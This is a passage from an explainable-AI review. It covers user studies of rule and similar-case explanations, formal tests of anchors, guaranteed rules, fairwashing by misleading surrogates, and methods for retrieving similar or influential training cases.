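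Explanations that satisfy readers may also lead them to rely too much on a system. Lage and colleagues mention a 2015 experiment by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan with a clinical decision support system, in which very detailed explanations increased both trust and over-reliance. With short explanations or none, people avoided over-reliance but trusted the system less. If this result holds generally, the explanation a doctor finds most convincing could also be the most harmful to her decisions.

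### Knowing what mattered without knowing what comes next

Reading a rule correctly is at best a start on understanding the model, because most rules apply to only a small share of cases. Researchers can measure understanding by taking the explanations away and asking people what the model will do in a new case. *Evaluating XAI* (Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested rules and similar cases this way, using an invented system that advised people with type 1 diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal.

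The participants were Dutch adults without diabetes who imagined having it. Each of two experiments had 45 participants, split equally into three groups that received rules, similar cases or no explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues avoided real patients because their knowledge of the disease varies a lot and includes misconceptions.

Each situation included three facts, such as the temperature, the hours slept and the alcohol the person planned to drink. Six factors affected the advice. For instance, more than one unit of alcohol meant less insulin, and less than six hours of sleep meant more insulin. Three other factors (water, caffeine and mood) had no effect.

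Both kinds of explanation contrasted the advice with the alternative. In an example from the paper, the rule explanation is that the system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30. The similar-case explanation is that yesterday it was 7 degrees and the same advice proved correct, whereas two months ago it was 31 degrees and a normal dose proved correct. The second case serves as a nearest unlike neighbour. Van der Waa and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves for a system whose rules they knew, so these explanations did not have the poor fidelity of many extracted rules.

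In the first experiment, participants went through 18 situations with the system's advice, and two of the groups also saw an explanation. They then saw 30 new situations without advice or explanations. For each one, they had to predict the advice and pick the factor that decided it.

Rules helped people pick the decisive factor. People without an explanation picked it almost 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and those given rules did significantly better. Similar cases made no significant difference, and neither type of explanation significantly improved people's predictions of the advice.

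People could name the factor but still not predict the advice any better. They may have remembered that sleep was decisive but forgotten whether the limit was six hours or seven. In conversations afterwards, most participants who had received explanations mentioned difficulty applying them to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule held. Van der Waa and colleagues plausibly conclude that explanations should give causes, but they did not test any that did.

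The lack of an effect on prediction is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an experiment with 15 people per group can miss a moderate benefit, and the task was easy enough to limit how much explanations could help. Van der Waa and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami in which rule explanations helped people understand how a system behaved, especially when the explanations covered why the system did something rather than why it didn't do something else.

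People who received rules rated their understanding higher than people who received no explanation. Yet across all participants, these ratings had almost no correlation with how well they predicted the system's advice (r = −0.007). The correlation with how well they identified the decisive factor was small enough to be due to chance (r = 0.192). Asking users whether an explanation made the system clear would therefore have given a misleading answer.

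### Following the advice of a system that errs

For the second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues recruited 45 new participants and introduced errors into the system. The correct doses still followed the original rules, but the system now used the wrong limits for exercise, temperature and tension. For example, a day above 26 degrees called for more insulin, but the system did not count a day as hot until it was above 31. As a result, its advice was right only 66.7% of the time.

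Participants first made 18 decisions with feedback, which showed them that the advice was wrong in six cases. They then made 30 more decisions, still with advice and explanations. In theory, a rule is ideal for this task because it states the faulty limit. Someone who read that the system's limit was 31 degrees and saw its advice fail at 28 could work out where it would fail again.

If participants reasoned this way, it didn't show in their decisions. Neither the group with rules nor the group with similar cases made significantly more correct decisions than the group without explanations, but both followed the advice more often. The difference was clear for similar cases (p < 0.001) and borderline for rules (p = 0.049). Van der Waa and colleagues obtained the rules result after excluding one participant who had followed the advice only a third of the time.

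Following advice more often is not bad in itself, but the study counted right and wrong advice together. Participants chose between only two doses, so switching to the advised dose made a decision correct if the advice was right and incorrect if it was wrong. If an explanation led someone to follow the advice in four more situations without changing the number of correct decisions, the advice must have been right in two of them and wrong in the other two. Right advice was twice as common as wrong advice, so if accuracy stayed level, the rate of over-reliance rose twice as much as the rate of under-reliance fell. The actual results were slightly better than this. Accuracy was a little higher with explanations, most of all with similar cases, but that could easily be chance.

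Participants couldn't judge their own performance either. How well they thought they could tell right advice from wrong did not correlate significantly with how many correct decisions they made (r = 0.146). On average, they believed the system was right about 75% of the time.

Different people took part in the two experiments, so the results can't show whether the people who understood the system best also made the best decisions with it. The participants also knew little about insulin beyond what the experiment had taught them. The reasoning of Chen, Feng and colleagues implies that such people would have difficulty finding a model's errors, whatever explanation they receive.

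### When an expert can see that a rule is wrong

An expert can also compare a rule with what she already knows. The best-known example is the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, which *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes as counter-intuitive to any physician. A doctor can reject this rule as a guide to treatment even if she can't predict the model's output for any patient.

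The rule fitted the data only because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients intensively. Caruana (2017), in the slides for *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner when they fall ill. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the treatment that made the rule fit the data.

The rule led the researchers to choose logistic regression over the neural networks, even though it was less accurate. On one of the two datasets, the neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that the model ranks every patient who died above every survivor. Caruana and colleagues explain that the researchers knew how to deal with asthma in a neural network, for example by removing that input or retraining without asthmatic patients, but could not rule out similar problems. For example,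 if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

A readable model is easier to correct. If the model is a set of rules, someone can delete the bad one. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers only needed to change one weight from negative to positive, or to zero. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* suggests instead adding an input that is highly correlated with asthma and retraining the model, which would then probably learn that asthma by itself raises the risk.

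The asthma rule therefore improved a decision about which model to use, not one about how to treat a patient. Doctors could make that decision using a medical fact they all know, without completely understanding the model or being able to predict it. This seems to be the most convincing argument for showing rules to experts, and it avoids the weak steps in the usual argument.

Whether a doctor notices such an error depends partly on luck, though. The asthma rule had a single condition, asthma, which it wrongly linked to a lower risk. If the algorithm had instead learned that patients under 50 with asthma and a normal temperature have a lower risk, the age and temperature conditions would have made the rule sound sensible. Extra conditions made some rules more plausible to the workers in Fürnkranz and colleagues' experiments, and they could do the same for a doctor. She would also be unlikely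 to object to a limit that was slightly off, like the ones in the insulin system. And she can only object to conditions she sees, so she would not notice the problem if the rule left asthma out.

It may take some work to find out whether a pattern that looks wrong really is wrong. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, using a graph for each input instead of rules. Chest pain and chronic lung disease both appeared to lower the risk. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but recommended investigating before removing anything from the model. The model also gave a lower risk to patients whose blood urea level was recorded as zero. Zero usually meant that nobody had measured it, presumably because the patient looked healthy. To recognise this, a reader has to know how the hospital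 kept its records, which medical training doesn't teach.

The pneumonia project is also a single case. It shows that people can catch a dangerous rule, but not how many such rules doctors would miss, or how many surprising but correct ones they would reject. Choosing a less accurate model also meant misjudging more patients in other ways.

### Health workers who repaired a model

*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing this use of expertise in an experiment. Its 70 participants were healthcare assistants, paramedics, trainees and nurses who had cared for people with diabetes. They worked with a model that predicted diabetes from eight inputs and was right 80% of the time. The model's training data came from 768 women and had known defects, including far too many zeros. Each participant had 15 minutes to improve the model's accuracy by changing the training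 data. They could remove inputs, exclude patients with extreme values, or choose listed problems for the system to correct automatically. The system then retrained the model and showed them the new accuracy.

One group of 25 saw summaries of the training data, with distributions, unusual values and a data quality score. Another group of 27 saw how important each input was to the model, along with the top rules from a surrogate model. The remaining 18 saw everything and produced significantly more accurate models than either of the other groups, with 16 of the 18 improving on the original model. The first two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

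Rules may have contributed to this, but the experiment can't show it, because everyone who saw rules also saw importance scores and there was no group without explanations. The group that saw everything also spent longer looking at the explanations and reported a heavier workload. Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who did not finish the survey or the task. If the three groups started at about the same size, the most demanding version lost the most people, and those who finished it may have been unusually motivated. Participants in all groups could also try repeatedly and keep their best result, so some of the improvement may have been luck. The experiment measured the model's accuracy, and nobody used the model to make decisions about patients.

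The group with the best models scored no higher than the others on a questionnaire, with right and wrong answers, that tested their understanding of the system. They also didn't feel that they understood the system better or trust it more. They got better results without any measurable gain in understanding, whereas in the insulin experiments rules helped people understand one aspect of a system without significantly improving their decisions. Either the questionnaire failed to measure the relevant understanding, or understanding the model matters less for this kind of work than people usually assume.

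Interviews with another 30 health workers suggest why rules and importance scores were not enough. Sixteen of the 30 said explanations of the model alone were insufficient or gave them nothing to act on. Participants tended to rely on their own knowledge to decide which inputs mattered. One said glucose was the most important variable for diabetes, and that some specialists might consider insulin important but nurses did not. Another could see that accuracy had gone up and the explanations had changed, but not why. Summaries of the data gave people something they could compare with their experience and then change.

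In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley repeated the task with 14 AI models in place of the health workers. Twelve tended towards the original ranking, with the full set of explanations first, data summaries second, and rules with importance scores last, but the agreement was clearly better than chance for only five. Kenny and colleagues warn that the ranking is fragile because the differences between the human groups were small. The original paper may also have been in the models' training data, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence of how another group of nurses would do.

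## When a rule claims more than the model does

A rule can describe a model accurately for some patients and still lead a doctor to expect the wrong prediction for others. This overgeneralisation happens in three ways. The doctor may apply the rule to patients it does not cover. The rule's stated precision may be wrong for the patients she cares about. Or the rule may match the model's predictions without capturing the reasons for them, so it fails when those reasons lead to a different prediction.

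### Reading a rule outside its coverage

The pneumonia rule about breathing rates of at least 30 and saturations below 92% covered 80 of the hospital's 1,000 patients. Another 120 patients breathed at least that fast but had saturations of 92% or more, and the model also predicted high risk for 74 of them. A doctor who saw only the rule could easily conclude that everyone it didn't cover was at low risk.

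She also can't conclude that the model ignores age just because the rule doesn't mention it. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) points out that several different sets of conditions can each be enough for the same prediction, so another rule for the same patient might well include age.

Printing the coverage next to the rule is an easy remedy. A doctor who reads "Applies to 8% of patients" can tell that the rule leaves out most patients, but not what the model predicts for them.

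### Precision depends on which cases are in the sample

A precision percentage alone doesn't show how the method sampled its cases. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a precursor of the anchors paper, explicitly includes the distribution of those cases in its definition of precision. Somebody has to choose that distribution, and a different choice can give a very different precision for the same rule and model.

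The pneumonia rule had a precision of 95% on the hospital's records. Only four of the 80 patients it covered had asthma, and the model predicted high risk for one of them, compared with 75 of the other 76. If the sampling method ignored the records and gave each made-up patient a 50% chance of having asthma, the precision would be 0.5 × 75/76 + 0.5 × 1/4, or about 62%. For patients with asthma alone, it would be 25%. All three figures are calculated correctly, but a doctor in an asthma clinic who relied on the 95% would be badly misled.

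### Testing anchors against every possible input

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested anchors for boosted trees, models that add up scores from many small decision trees. They translated each model into logical constraints and gave these to a solver, a program that either finds a solution to a set of constraints or proves that none exists. The solver searched all possible inputs, rather than a sample, for one that met an anchor's conditions but received a different prediction.

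A small model that classifies animals illustrates the problem. For a pit viper, the anchor was the rule that an animal without hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

On larger models, the share of anchors with at least one counterexample was 3.0% for loans, 80.5% for income, 84.4% and 99.4% for two sets of re-arrest records, and 99.7% for German credit records. When Ignatiev and colleagues treated the top inputs from LIME, a feature attribution method, as if they were rules, between 24.0% and 94.1% of these also had counterexamples.

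These numbers are less damning than they sound, because an anchor with a threshold of 95% allows for exceptions, but the test counts an anchor as a failure if even one exists among all possible inputs. Many of those inputs could never occur, such as an unmarried husband in the income data. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) acknowledges this objection and reports that results were less negative on average in later tests that took some background knowledge into account. He still considers anchors unsuitable where mistakes could be catastrophic.

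Counting a rule's exceptions is more informative than finding one. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues did this in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* for small neural networks whose weights and internal signals are all either −1 or 1, which makes them easy to translate into logic. For each of 300 cases per dataset, they took the possible inputs that met the anchor's conditions and estimated the share for which the network made the same prediction. The anchor algorithm reported an average precision of about 0.99. The estimated shares differed from the reported figures by an average of 0.13 for loans, 0.25 for re-arrest and 0.34 for income, and were generally lower. Income rules with a reported precision of 99% therefore held, on average, for only about 65% of the possible inputs that met their conditions.

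Narodytska and colleagues then counted only inputs that differed from the original case in at most half of the remaining features. The average gap fell to 0.08 for loans, 0.21 for re-arrest and 0.20 for income.

The two figures probably differ because the anchor algorithm samples rows that resemble the data, whereas the count gives every possible combination equal weight. Random sampling itself is probably not the cause, since Narodytska and colleagues note that it would also have measured precision over all possible inputs efficiently. If a loan officer's applicants resemble the people in the data, the anchor's own figure may be more useful to her. The lower figure is a reason for caution with unusual applicants and when using the model on a new population.

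*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) describes a faster program for this kind of counting, and a separate program can check its results, but it still works only for binarized networks.

### Rules with a guarantee

The same solvers can produce a rule with no exceptions at all. Researchers call it an abductive explanation. It is a set $S$ of the inputs of the present case $x$ such that, for the model $f$ and every possible input $z$,

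$$z_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f(z) = f(x),$$

and such that the guarantee would fail if any member of $S$ were missing. In other words, fixing these values fixes the prediction, whatever happens to the rest.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes the standard algorithm, which starts with every input fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, the solver checks whether the prediction could now change. If it could, the algorithm fixes that input again. Ignatiev and colleagues work through the example of a bear, which their model classifies as a mammal. Giving milk adds 0.36 to the mammal score, and no other class can score more than 0.29. The algorithm can therefore release every other input, which leaves the rule that an animal that gives milk is a mammal.

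A guaranteed rule would have exposed the asthma problem. Having asthma would by itself have reversed the prediction for the 71-year-old with pneumonia, so every guaranteed rule for him has to include the absence of asthma. An anchor with a threshold of 95% left that condition out. More generally, Marques-Silva explains that an input appears in at least one guaranteed rule exactly when it appears in at least one minimal set of changes that would reverse the prediction.

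The rules are longer, however. Ignatiev and colleagues compared anchors with guaranteed rules on the same five datasets. They also computed the shortest possible guaranteed rule, since a rule from which nothing can be removed isn't always the shortest. For example, one prediction might follow from two inputs together and also from a third input alone.

| Dataset | Inputs | Conditions in the anchor | In a guaranteed rule | In the shortest one | Seconds for a guaranteed rule | Seconds for the shortest |
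|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Income | 12 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.41 | 1.58 |
| Re-arrest (COMPAS) | 11 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Re-arrest (North Carolina) | 15 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.29 | 1.18 |
| German credit | 21 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 8.26 | 63.02 |

All figures are averages, and the times are for repairing anchors that had failed the test. The extra conditions make a rule cover fewer cases. The basic definition reduces coverage further by fixing exact values, so a guaranteed rule for the pneumonia patient could require a breathing rate of exactly 31.

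Computing time is a bigger obstacle for neural networks. The standard algorithm needs one query per input, but each query is a hard problem, and finding the shortest rule can take exponentially many queries. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), the shortest guaranteed explanations are feasible only for networks with 20 to 60 internal units. On image classifiers with about 230,000 units, several hours of computation per image found no counterexamples, so the search could not show that any pixel was necessary.

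*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on how much a whole group of pixels could shift the prediction, and leaves the group out of the explanation if the limit is low enough. This produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a widely used type of image network, on a standard set of small photographs. Because the limit may overstate the actual shift, the explanation may contain pixels it doesn't need. The guarantee also holds only while the omitted pixels stay within a set range.

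*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reduces the number of solver queries from exponential to linear for some networks that add up separate scores for inputs and groups of inputs. But according to the paper, the solvers still can't handle state-of-the-art networks.

As a compromise, a rule can guarantee that the prediction stays the same for at least, say, 95% of possible inputs. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) computes such rules, with a time limit of ten minutes each. This gives "almost always" an explicit, defensible meaning, but a doctor would still have to ask whether her patients resemble those inputs.

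### The right predictions for the wrong reasons

High precision does not show that a rule contains the model's reasons, even if the sample is exactly the right one. Suppose a bank's model rejects every foreign citizen and approves everyone else. Citizenship is the forbidden feature F. The permitted feature P is a credit history of less than five years. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 are foreign citizens, and P coincides with F in 970 cases:

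| | Short credit history | Longer credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign citizens | 185 | 15 |
| Other applicants | 15 | 785 |

The bank now explains its model with the rule that the model rejects applicants with short credit histories and approves the rest. The rule gives the same answer as the model for 185 + 785 = 970 applicants, a fidelity of 97%, but it does not include citizenship. A foreign applicant who reads the rule may wait until her credit history is long enough and apply again, only for the model to reject her again.

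Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that even perfect fidelity does not rule this out. If a permitted feature always has the same value as a forbidden one, a rule about the permitted feature matches every prediction of a model that uses only the forbidden one. They also prove a result for less perfect stand-ins. Call a model or explanation acceptable if it uses the features users want to see and none that they object to. Then there is an acceptable explanation of the unacceptable model that disagrees with it in at most

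$$e + 2\varepsilon_R + \varepsilon_A$$

of all cases. Here $e$ is the disagreement of the best explanation of any kind, $\varepsilon_R$ is how often the best acceptable model differs from the real one, and $\varepsilon_A$ is the extra disagreement from explaining that acceptable model in acceptable terms only. If these are 1%, 1% and 0.5%, a misleading explanation with a fidelity of at least 96.5% exists.

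The strange inputs that made the formal tests of anchors look too harsh are useful here. If foreign citizenship and short credit histories always went together, no test on real applicants could show which one the model used. A solver would also check the case of a foreign citizen with a long credit history, so any guaranteed rule for this model would have to mention citizenship. But the solver needs the model itself, and a bank that is hiding something is unlikely to provide it.

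### Law students and a model for bail decisions

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such an explanation would mislead people with relevant training. Of their 47 law students, 16 reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and 31 reported at least some familiarity. The data covered about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts had released on bail, with 37 features for each. The students first marked which features a model should and shouldn't use. They objected most to race and gender, and they most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

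Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. For example, it classified African American men who did not pay rent as risky. It classified 83% of defendants correctly. Because the model was itself a set of rules, the researchers could show it to some participants to find out whether they would trust it if they knew how it worked.

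The researchers explained this model with an algorithm that selects simple if-then rules that closely match its predictions. To produce a misleading explanation, they removed every candidate rule that mentioned race or gender and made the algorithm favor the features the students wanted. They also made two other explanations for comparison. Each of 41 students saw either the real model or one of the three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

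| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and failure to appear | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Misleading explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, so the difference between 70% and 88% could be chance. The difference between these two groups and the other two is much too large to be chance. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The reasons they gave were mostly about whether race and gender appeared.

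The students applied a sensible test, and almost all of those who saw race and gender in the rules rejected the model. Doctors could reject the asthma rule in the same way because they could see it. In the bail study, the researchers had asked the experts what would alarm them, then produced rules that left it out.

The participants were students, not judges, and they assessed only one model. They also answered a question about trust but made no bail decisions. Still, people do have to decide whether to deploy a model, and they might well consult a global explanation when they do.

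The remaining six students could explore the model by asking for different explanations, for example of how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. This is encouraging, but six students are very little evidence, and this approach depends on the user knowing what to ask.

### Hiding discrimination from an auditor

A simple audit comparing rejection rates would show that something is wrong with the bank's rule about credit histories. The rule leaves out citizenship, but it rejects 185 of 200 foreign citizens (92.5%) and 15 of 800 other applicants (1.9%).

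*Fairwashing* (2019) considers a more thorough deception, in which the surrogate's decisions also look fairer. Fairwashing means choosing a surrogate with high fidelity but much less unfairness than the model, where unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) tests surrogates that are less than half as unfair as the models they explain. When the surrogates were simple weighted sums, their fidelity stayed above 92% for income, 96% for marketing, 81% for re-arrest and 90% for credit default.

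An auditor would usually not have caught such a surrogate by testing it on people the company had not prepared for, because its fidelity and unfairness were similar on new cases. Many surrogates also transferred to other models. One surrogate for a neural network that predicted income had 95% fidelity to that network and 93% to 95% fidelity to three other models trained on the same task.

Comparing the surrogate's errors across groups is more promising. The bank's rule has a fidelity of 92.5% for foreign citizens and 98.1% for everyone else. The direction of the errors is even more informative, because all 15 errors about foreign citizens predict approval where the model rejects, and all 15 about other applicants predict rejection where the model approves. Both kinds of error make the bank look fairer than it is.

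In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues turned this pattern into a test that needs only the model's decisions, the surrogate's decisions and each person's group. In their experiments, misleading surrogates differed far more between groups than honest ones. If a company knew about the test and tried to evade it, its surrogate would still show a gap of more than ten percentage points between the groups.

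The test can't be perfect, because honest surrogates also understate unfairness. Suppose the model approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, and an honest surrogate approves 95% of the people the model approves and 3% of those it rejects, equally in both groups. The surrogate's approval rates are then 58.2% and 39.8%, a gap of 18.4 points instead of 20. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that an imperfect surrogate of an unfair model always shrinks the gap when its error rates are the same for both groups. An auditor therefore has to decide how much shrinkage is suspicious. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) likewise concludes that nobody can eliminate fairwashing.

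A company can also tamper with the model instead of the explanation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, two feature attribution methods that query a model with artificial inputs. These inputs look different from real applicants, so a discriminatory model can detect them and give harmless outputs. Methods that extract rules from made-up cases may well be vulnerable to the same attack. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a measure that always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones in a repeat of this attack, but the test used feature attributions, not rules.

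### Using a model made of rules

When the model is itself a set of rules, people can see the rules it uses, without a surrogate that could conceal them. Nearly all the students who saw the bail model's actual rules rejected it.

People can still misread the reasons for a single prediction. Marques-Silva describes a small decision tree in which one path tests five inputs, although two of them are enough to guarantee the prediction. He also finds the opposite problem in rule lists, where the conditions on one line may not guarantee the prediction by themselves, as in the Titanic list. He therefore recommends computing guaranteed explanations for these models too, which is quick for trees.

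Unnecessary conditions do not make an explanation false, and they matter little in a small tree. Marques-Silva replies that if redundancy were acceptable, an explanation could just as well list every input. That seems too strong, since a reader can cope with one unnecessary condition much more easily than with thirty.

A model made of rules can also be unfair. If the bank replaced its original model with the credit-history rule, the rule would be a completely faithful explanation of the decisions, but the bank would still reject 92.5% of foreign citizens and 1.9% of everyone else. The rule contains nothing about citizenship, so someone would have to count the decisions for each group to discover this.

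## How similar cases are chosen

A computer needs a formula to find a similar case, and a different formula may select a patient with the opposite outcome. A similar case can still look safer than a rule, because it is one patient's record and contains no general condition that could turn out to be false.

### One patient and two possible neighbours

The 71-year-old breathes 31 times a minute and has an oxygen saturation of 90%. Suppose the hospital can compare him with two earlier patients, neither of whom had asthma. Patient A was 70, breathed 24 times a minute, had a saturation of 95% and survived. Patient B was 55, breathed 32 times a minute, had a saturation of 89% and died. Patient A was almost the same age as him but much less ill, while Patient B was about as ill but 16 years younger.

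A common way to compare them is a weighted distance,

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i \left(\frac{x_i - q_i}{s_i}\right)^2},$$

where $q_i$ is the present patient's value for input $i$, $x_i$ is the earlier patient's value, $s_i$ is a scale and $w_i$ is a weight. The scales are there because years, breaths and percentage points are different units. Let 10 years count as much as 5 breaths a minute or 3 percentage points of saturation, and set every weight to 1. The distance to A is then $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 1.4^2 + 1.67^2} = 2.18$ and the distance to B is $\sqrt{1.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.33^2} = 1.65$, so the doctor sees B, who died. If the squared age term counts four times as much, A is nearer and she sees a survivor.

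| Measure | Distance to A (survived) | Distance to B (died) | Nearer patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw differences, no scales | 8.66 | 16.06 | A |
| Scaled, equal weights | 2.18 | 1.65 | B |
| Scaled, age weighted 4 times | 2.19 | 3.22 | A |
| Scaled, weights of 6 for breathing, 3 for saturation and 1 for age | 4.48 | 1.77 | B |

The switch from B to A happens when the weight on age reaches about 1.8, and a doctor could justify a weight above or below that.

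### Weights taken from the model

Only the measure in the last row of the table depends on the model, because it weights features in proportion to their attributions for this patient. Each of the other measures would pick the same neighbour for any model, even one that ignored breathing rate, so the neighbour it picks can't explain why this model predicted high risk.

Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, address this with a "twin system", which pairs a neural network with a nearest-neighbour system that uses the same dataset. The network makes the predictions, and the nearest-neighbour system retrieves similar cases using weights extracted from the network. According to *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019), a South Korean group was comparing ways of extracting these weights from around 1999, before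 the term "twin system" was in use. Some methods apply one set of global weights to every case, while others use local weights that differ between cases. Local weights suit a model in which, for example, age matters more when saturation is low.

Kenny and Keane's own method compares the contributions of the inputs instead of their values. In a model that adds up weighted inputs, the contribution of input $i$ is $c_i = w_i x_i$, and two patients count as similar if each input contributes a similar amount to both predictions. A neural network has no single weight for each input, so the method estimates the contributions with a feature attribution. Errors in the attribution can therefore affect which case is chosen.

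To test the weights, Kenny and Keane made predictions from the retrieved neighbours and counted how often they matched the network's. Across seven tabular datasets, this fidelity averaged 91% without weights, 94% to 95% with global weights, and 99% with the best version of the contributions method. They had first removed the training cases that the network misclassified, which raised the figures but did not appreciably change the ranking of the methods. Some of the agreement may also come from the design of the contributions method. When there are several classes, it computes each case's contributions to the class the network predicted for that case, so cases with the same prediction will tend to look alike.

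### Distance inside a network

Software can compare two X-rays by measuring the distance between their internal representations in an image network. An internal representation is a list of numbers, shorter than the list of pixels, that the network computes from the image layer by layer. The numbers are called activations and record how strongly the network's units respond to the image. Comparing the X-rays pixel by pixel works badly, because moving the patient slightly changes most of the pixels.

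Kenny and Keane tried this on photographs and handwritten digits, with lists of 128 or 1,000 numbers. Neighbours chosen by activations matched the network's predictions 85% of the time on average, compared with 99.6% for neighbours chosen by contributions. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) defines a contribution as an activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the predicted class. For example, a pacemaker on a chest X-ray might produce large activations that have no bearing on pneumonia. The nearest cases by activations could then all be other patients with pacemakers, whereas the device would have little effect on which cases were nearest by contributions.

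Neighbours chosen this way sometimes explain an error. In one of Kenny and Keane's examples, the network classified a handwritten 6 as a 0. The three nearest training images were all zeros that looked like sixes, so the mistake was reasonable given the network's training data.

### The most influential case may look nothing like the patient

A developer might instead ask which training case did most to produce the prediction. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, describe a measure of this by Koh and Liang, which they define as

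$$\text{influence}(z) = \ell(\hat\theta_{-z}) - \ell(\hat\theta).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the model's settings after training on every case, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for its settings after training on all but $z$. The loss $\ell$ is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the prediction being explained. Influence is high if leaving out $z$ would have made the model much less confident in that prediction.

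If the 71-year-old's score of 0.72 is read as the probability of high risk, the loss is 0.329. If the training data include patient B and 200 others with almost the same readings, retraining without B would barely change the model, because the others provide nearly the same information. If the score fell to 0.719, B's influence would be 0.0014. Patient C, by contrast, might be a 45-year-old with normal readings who died unexpectedly. The model fits her badly, so she has a large effect on its settings. If leaving her out lowered the score to 0.70, her influence would be 0.028, about 20 times B's. C is no use to a doctor as a precedent, but a developer would want to know about her, especially if her record contains a mistake.

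Retraining a model once for every case takes too long, so researchers estimate influence from gradients. A case's gradient measures how much its loss would change with a small change in each of the model's parameters, and it tends to be large for cases the model fits badly.

### Testing the measures

Hanawa and colleagues put 14 measures through three tests, using two datasets each of images, texts and tables. They regard these as minimum requirements:

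- The measure should depend on the model. If it ranks the training cases in nearly the same order for a trained network and for one with random settings, it fails.
- The top-ranked case should belong to the class that the model predicted.
- The top-ranked case should belong to the same subclass. The researchers merged the original classes at random into two large ones and trained a model to tell those apart. For a correctly classified cat, the measure then had to find another cat, not just another member of the merged class.

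| Measure | Depends on the model | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance on raw inputs | No | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Distance in the last internal layer | Yes | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Influence | Yes | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Angle between gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75.3% |

According to *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), the expected score of a random choice on the class test is one divided by the number of classes, or 10% with ten equally common classes. Influence did poorly because it kept selecting the few training cases with extremely large gradients, whatever their class. The angle between two gradients does not depend on their size, so comparing angles did not favor those cases.

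Hanawa and colleagues recommend the angle between gradients, but it had a head start on the class test. A gradient depends on a case's recorded class as well as its inputs. For a simple model, they show that the measure equals

$$\cos(r, r') \times \cos(x, x'),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the inputs of the two cases and $r$ and $r'$ are the errors in their predicted probabilities. The first factor can't be negative when the classes match, but it can be when they differ. On the subclass test, where this gives no help, the lead was much smaller. An angle computed from all the internal layers together scored 73.8%, although that measure failed the first test on some datasets.

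A more basic problem with the class test is that it counts a neighbour with a different outcome as a failure. Hanawa and colleagues argue that an explanation such as "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" would lead people to ignore a model even when it is right. That may be so, but when the model is wrong, a contradictory neighbour could alert a doctor to the error. A measure that passes the test 99.6% of the time almost never ranks such a neighbour first. The test therefore favours explanations that support the prediction, which could increase over-reliance on the model.

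### Networks that predict by comparing prototypes

All these methods look for similar cases after a model has made its prediction, whereas a prototype network makes its prediction by comparing the input with such cases. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes one such network, ProtoPMed-EEG. It sorts intensive care patients' electroencephalograms (EEGs), which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity, into six classes: seizures, four other potentially harmful patterns, and everything else.

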